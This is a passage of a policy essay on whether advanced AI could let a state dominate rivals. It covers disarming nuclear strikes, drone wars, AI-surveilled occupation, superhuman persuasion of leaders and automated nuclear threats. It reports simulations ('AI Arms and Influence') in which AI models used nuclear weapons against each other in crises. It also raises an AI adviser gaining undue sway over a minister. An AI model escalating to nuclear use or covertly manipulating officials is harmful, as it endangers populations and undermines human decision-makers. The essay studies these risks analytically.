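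Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defense University, raised similar questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human intelligence, in the military newspaper PLA Daily in January 2025. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. They thought the weaker side in a future war might never get a chance to act, and asked whether simulations could settle a war before it began. They also asked whether AI could change an enemy's will to fight without bloodshed, by falsifying battlefield information and shaping public opinion in advance.

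They expected war to remain a way of forcing an enemy to submit. They also warned that AGI could make leaders recklessly overconfident, and recalled that cyberweapons had once inspired exaggerated hopes. Chinese military writers have since concentrated on more practical uses of AI, so the article is evidence of serious interest but not of an official plan.

### How these weapons would win

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reviews experts' statements and uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first country with sufficiently advanced AI could cheaply neutralise its opponents' defences. Schelling called neutralising defences brute force. The table sorts the main proposals by how they would produce a victory.

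| Proposed capability | What it would do | How it would win |
|---|---|---|
| Finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher | Expose the target's nuclear weapons to attack | Force |
| Near-perfect missile defence | Make retaliation fail | Denial |
| Huge numbers of autonomous drones | Overwhelm the target's army | Force, or denial if the government gives up first |
| Convincing false information on the battlefield | Mislead commanders | Denial |
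| A cyberweapon that destroys infrastructure | Cut off supplies to the army and to civilians | Denial and punishment |
| Superhuman persuasion | Change what people want | A change of will, without harm |

Only the last two involve civilian will, and the cyberweapon depends only partly on breaking it, because a government whose army can't fuel its trucks may surrender whatever the public thinks.

Nobody has explained in detail how a lead in AI would become a lead in these weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes this as one of the difficult steps for an American project to dominate AI, and lists how to do it as a research question. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development.

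Rivals might also intervene first. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a race for monopoly because they expect other powers to sabotage it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.

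### Disarming the target

A country without weapons has to put up with whatever the attacker does next. The United States and Israel destroyed much of Iran's military power in 2026, but Iran could still attack tankers, which was enough for it to keep bargaining. Surviving weapons matter even more when the country under attack is a nuclear power.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might defeat a country's second strike, its ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. An attacker could destroy all the country's nuclear weapons, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or stop the response with missile defences. Submarines are the biggest obstacle to destroying all the weapons. Seawater blocks radar, and navies have made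 submarines so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but defenders could jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets.

Pimpale (2026) makes the opposite case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming a nuclear power is mainly too expensive, not physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends stopping them. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no comparable AI, the country ahead in AI could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could also afford enough radar satellites to spot submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones to follow them. Pimpale thinks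 AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cut in costs look optimistic. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale reasonably replies that parts are expensive largely because of the research and testing behind them, but metal, factories and launches would still cost money.

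An attacker also needs to be nearly certain of success. If, to use invented numbers, it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten would be only 60 percent. At 99 percent for each, the chance would rise to 90 percent, still leaving one chance in ten that at least one submarine survived. Winter-Levy says each can carry as many as 200 warheads, and missile defences that stopped 95 percent of those would let ten through. Lalwani wonders whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was.

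Fast progress could weaken these objections, because countermeasures take years. Generous and colleagues point out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. In their scenario, before the last of the twelve submarines went on its first patrol, sensors would be 50 years ahead of those expected when it retired.

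But progress in undersea sensing requires experiments at sea and a lot of equipment, so AI will probably speed it up less than progress in fields such as mathematics, where AI can do the whole job on a computer.

If a disarming strike did become feasible, the attacker might never need to launch it. Pimpale expects that a country with this ability could credibly threaten to win almost any war. A rival government would then give in because it was helpless, and its citizens' mood would hardly matter.

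### Outlasting the target

North Vietnam won partly by fighting on until Americans tired of the war. An attacker's public might tolerate a war indefinitely if machines did the fighting and few of its soldiers died. Zegart makes this argument about drones in *Cheap fights, credible threats*, and expects them to become able to operate in hostile airspace. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that AI would make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

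Research only partly supports the idea that countries use force more readily when their own soldiers aren't at risk. Earlier experiments found that people are more willing to support force in such cases. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) suggests that these experiments may overstate the effect, possibly because people who read about a drone strike may also picture an easier or more accurate mission. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) finds that existing research leaves it unclear how unmanned weapons affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force.

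The war in Afghanistan is a more realistic test. From 2015 to 2020, fewer than 30 American service members died there each year, and the war continued with little protest at home. Low casualties gave Washington more time, but the Taliban outlasted it despite losing far more fighters.

This route depends too much on the idea that a public tires of war because its soldiers die. Wars also cost money and disrupt trade. Iran put pressure on American voters through fuel prices, and replacing soldiers with robots would not protect voters from those. The target can also use cheap drones to spare its own soldiers, and it has more at stake than the attacker.

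A long drone campaign also makes it harder to offer the target a way out. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto, summarised in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), found that drones worked well for harming terrorist groups but poorly for communicating clear threats and for assuring people that restraint would follow if they complied.

### Ruling without consent

An attacker that has occupied a country doesn't need its government to concede. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". In the past, occupiers needed many soldiers and police. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 600,000 for a country of 30 million. If cameras, phone monitoring and armed drones let one person do the work of four, 150,000 would be enough.

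China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, is the clearest evidence that software can help a state control people without their consent. A police system there combined data from checkpoints, cameras and other records to flag people for investigation. According to a leaked official bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the detention camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

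But China had governed Xinjiang for decades and had a large police force to make the arrests. A foreign army would first have to win the war, probably while neighbouring countries armed the resistance. No army has yet ruled a hostile foreign country mainly with machines. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, describes the central problems of fighting insurgents as protecting troops from surprise attacks and identifying the enemy without harming civilians. Robots can help protect troops by taking their place, but identifying the enemy takes information that people may refuse to give.

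What the occupier wants also matters. It needs few people to hold empty land or a mine, but a modern economy needs workers, and workers can strike, do their jobs badly or leave. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour. If that happened, conquered people would lose some of this bargaining power, and their consent would matter less.

### Weisiger's reply

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AGI would bring real military advantages that are easy to exaggerate. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives several reasons, some of which depend more than others on AI staying close to its present ability.

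**Adversaries adapt.** Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. If an army tosses a coin to decide which of two valleys to attack through, a defender with troops for only one valley will guess wrong half the time, however clever it is. But a defender with enough cheap drones for both valleys doesn't have to guess, so unpredictability helps less against an enemy that is far ahead. Weisiger also expects military AGI to have blind spots that enemies can exploit, but this extrapolates from the odd mistakes of current AI, which may not persist.

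**Important computers are offline.** Weisiger accepts that AGI might find weaknesses in networks far better than people can, but sees no reliable way for it to reach machines that aren't connected to the internet. This is too confident even about today's technology. The American and Israeli cyberattack Stuxnet hit Iran's Natanz nuclear facility although its systems were offline, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*.

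In a war between strong armies, fast, intelligent weapons would be obvious targets, and few would survive for long. An army could use them only as quickly as its factories replaced them. Pimpale expects AI to loosen this limit by designing weapons and running factories, but building the factories and power stations would still take time.

**Nuclear weapons still deter.** Weisiger assumes that hiding them will remain easier than finding them, so a sudden advance in sensors could undermine this point more than any of his others.

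**Political control is hard.** The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength. Better AI does little to make control easier if an occupier wants people's cooperation, but it could help a great deal if the occupier wants only obedience.

**Propaganda can backfire.** Weisiger doesn't believe any message could make citizens, soldiers or officials act against their core interests. He expects people to resist more if they suspect that calls for compromise come from an enemy's AI. The experiment in which a rumour made Taiwanese people more hostile to China fits this, but the argument doesn't apply if people never suspect the source.

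Adaptation also takes time, and a country can't develop a countermeasure in a war that lasts two days. Lalwani says that very rapid progress in AI could change her conclusions about nuclear deterrence, and it could change most of Weisiger's conclusions too.

### What superhuman persuasion would look like

Superhuman persuasion would mean AI that could reliably change what people want most, including their wish not to live under foreign rule. This is still hypothetical. Today's chatbots mostly change opinions on policy, and the changes shrink over time. Pruet and colleagues list the ability to predict and shape behaviour among the main uncertainties about AI and security.

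Weisiger could be right that some interests are too strong for any argument to overcome. Persuasion can't change the facts about an occupier that give a family reason to fear it. The best reason to take the hypothesis seriously is that persuading a whole society may be unnecessary. A few people made the decisive choices in Tokyo in 1945 and Belgrade in 1999. A minister who consulted the same AI adviser every day for years would give it far more access than any propagandist has had.

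Several findings would count as early evidence:

- The effects keep growing as models improve, even when researchers hold the number and length of the messages constant.
- People change beliefs that are central to their identity or safety, such as their religion or their willingness to live under occupation.
- The changes last for months while friends and opponents argue the other side.
- People give up something valuable as a result, such as their savings or a career.
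- It works on people who know that an enemy controls the AI.

Fraud may offer an early warning outside the laboratory, because criminals profit directly from persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI callers began to take large sums from a much higher share of the people they called than skilled human swindlers do, that would be more worrying than another rise in survey scores.

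### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation could also make nuclear threats against a nuclear power more believable. Such threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would probably be suicidal. Schelling compared the problem to two climbers tied together. Neither will believe that the other would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. Handing the decision to a machine goes further, because it removes the fear of retaliation that would hold a person back. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand. If it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

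Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on members of the British public and members of parliament (MPs), using a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of this threat humans controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one version, and each MP read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

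| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No (39% against 38.5%) |
| Less support for crossing Putin's red line | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental launch seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

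The 2023 version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments to make the test harder. They suggest that MPs may have been more willing to back down because they felt less sure what a machine would do, or because an automated threat would give them an easier excuse to offer voters.

The explicit threats, automated or not, also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, they led the British public to see Russia as more dangerous and made people more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that their findings don't mean states should automate nuclear launches, because doing so could make nuclear war more likely. They worry that the possible advantage will tempt some governments anyway.

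Respondents in the experiments knew that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. The scenario is also closer to deterrence than to breaking a society's will, because Putin wanted to keep other countries out of a war and Britain was not yet under attack.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises between AI models, and using nuclear weapons made the opposing model back down in only 4 of 28 cases. Such simulations are weak evidence about governments, but the result doesn't support the idea that a machine's willingness to launch will frighten a rival into backing down.

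Automation would add little to the threat of conventional bombing, because people already believe it. Residents of Kyiv don't doubt that Russia will attack again. In the invented example from Pape's formula, resisting is worth 60 − 50 × 0.8 = 20. If automation made the punishment certain, it would still be worth 60 − 50 = 10, and the target would hold out. Nuclear threats are different because the harm is enormous and the probability tiny. If the harm is 10,000 and its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, the value of resisting falls from 60 − 30 = 30 to 60 − 80 = −20, so the target would give in.

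Automation may also make it harder for an attacker to promise that the punishment will stop. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025) argues that autonomous, very fast weapons could make threats more credible but undermine reassurance, because the target may doubt that anyone can call them off in time. In principle, code could commit an attacker to stopping as well as to striking. Delaney considers a similar idea, in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a new AI without that rule. The United States might be reluctant to accept such a limit, and its rivals would have to trust that the rule was real.

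Fear of a disarming strike could push countries towards automated launch. Horowitz (2026) argues in the Texas National Security Review that nuclear powers confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. An attacker that got better at finding submarines might therefore push its enemy to automate missile launches.

### Using everything at once

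Russia already combines many of these methods, attacking Ukraine with an army, missiles, drones, hackers and propaganda, yet most Ukrainians still reject its terms. More capable AI might make each method somewhat stronger. The table uses the same invented starting point to show what could happen if no single method was enough. The chance of bearing the cost, p(C), stays at 0.8 throughout.

| What the attacker does | B | p(B) | C | R |
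|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.6 | 50 | 20 |
| Causes longer blackouts | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 12 |
| Uses better drones at the front | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Persuades some people that the stake matters less | 95 | 0.6 | 50 | 17 |
| Does all three | 95 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 |
| Does all three, and people react with anger | 110 | 0.5 | 60 | 7 |
| Causes the same anger, but the army is close to defeat | 110 | 0.2 | 60 | −26 |

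In the formula, the separate effects lower R by 8, 10 and 3. Together they lower it by 20.5, which is close to their sum and just enough to make the target concede. But people may recognise the blackouts, drones and messages as parts of one assault and become angry enough to cancel out the gain.

Anger makes less difference as defeat approaches because it raises B, the value of the stake, which the formula multiplies by the chance of success. In the table, anger adds 15 to B, which makes resisting worth 7.5 points more when the chance of success is 0.5 but only 3 points more when it is 0.2. A combined campaign is therefore least likely to backfire when its military part is already succeeding.

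The methods can also undermine each other. A blackout that disables phones stops the attacker's chatbots from reaching people. Visible attacks make calls for peace look like enemy propaganda. Very fast automated strikes leave no time for a frightened public to pressure its government, or for the government to negotiate.

But some combinations of methods could do more than the table suggests. A cyberattack on phone networks would make a fake order to surrender harder to check, and precise strikes on repair crews could make a hacked blackout last for weeks. No experiment has measured how people react to several of these methods together. Schwartz and Horowitz measured backlash to a single kind of threat, among respondents who read about it in safety.
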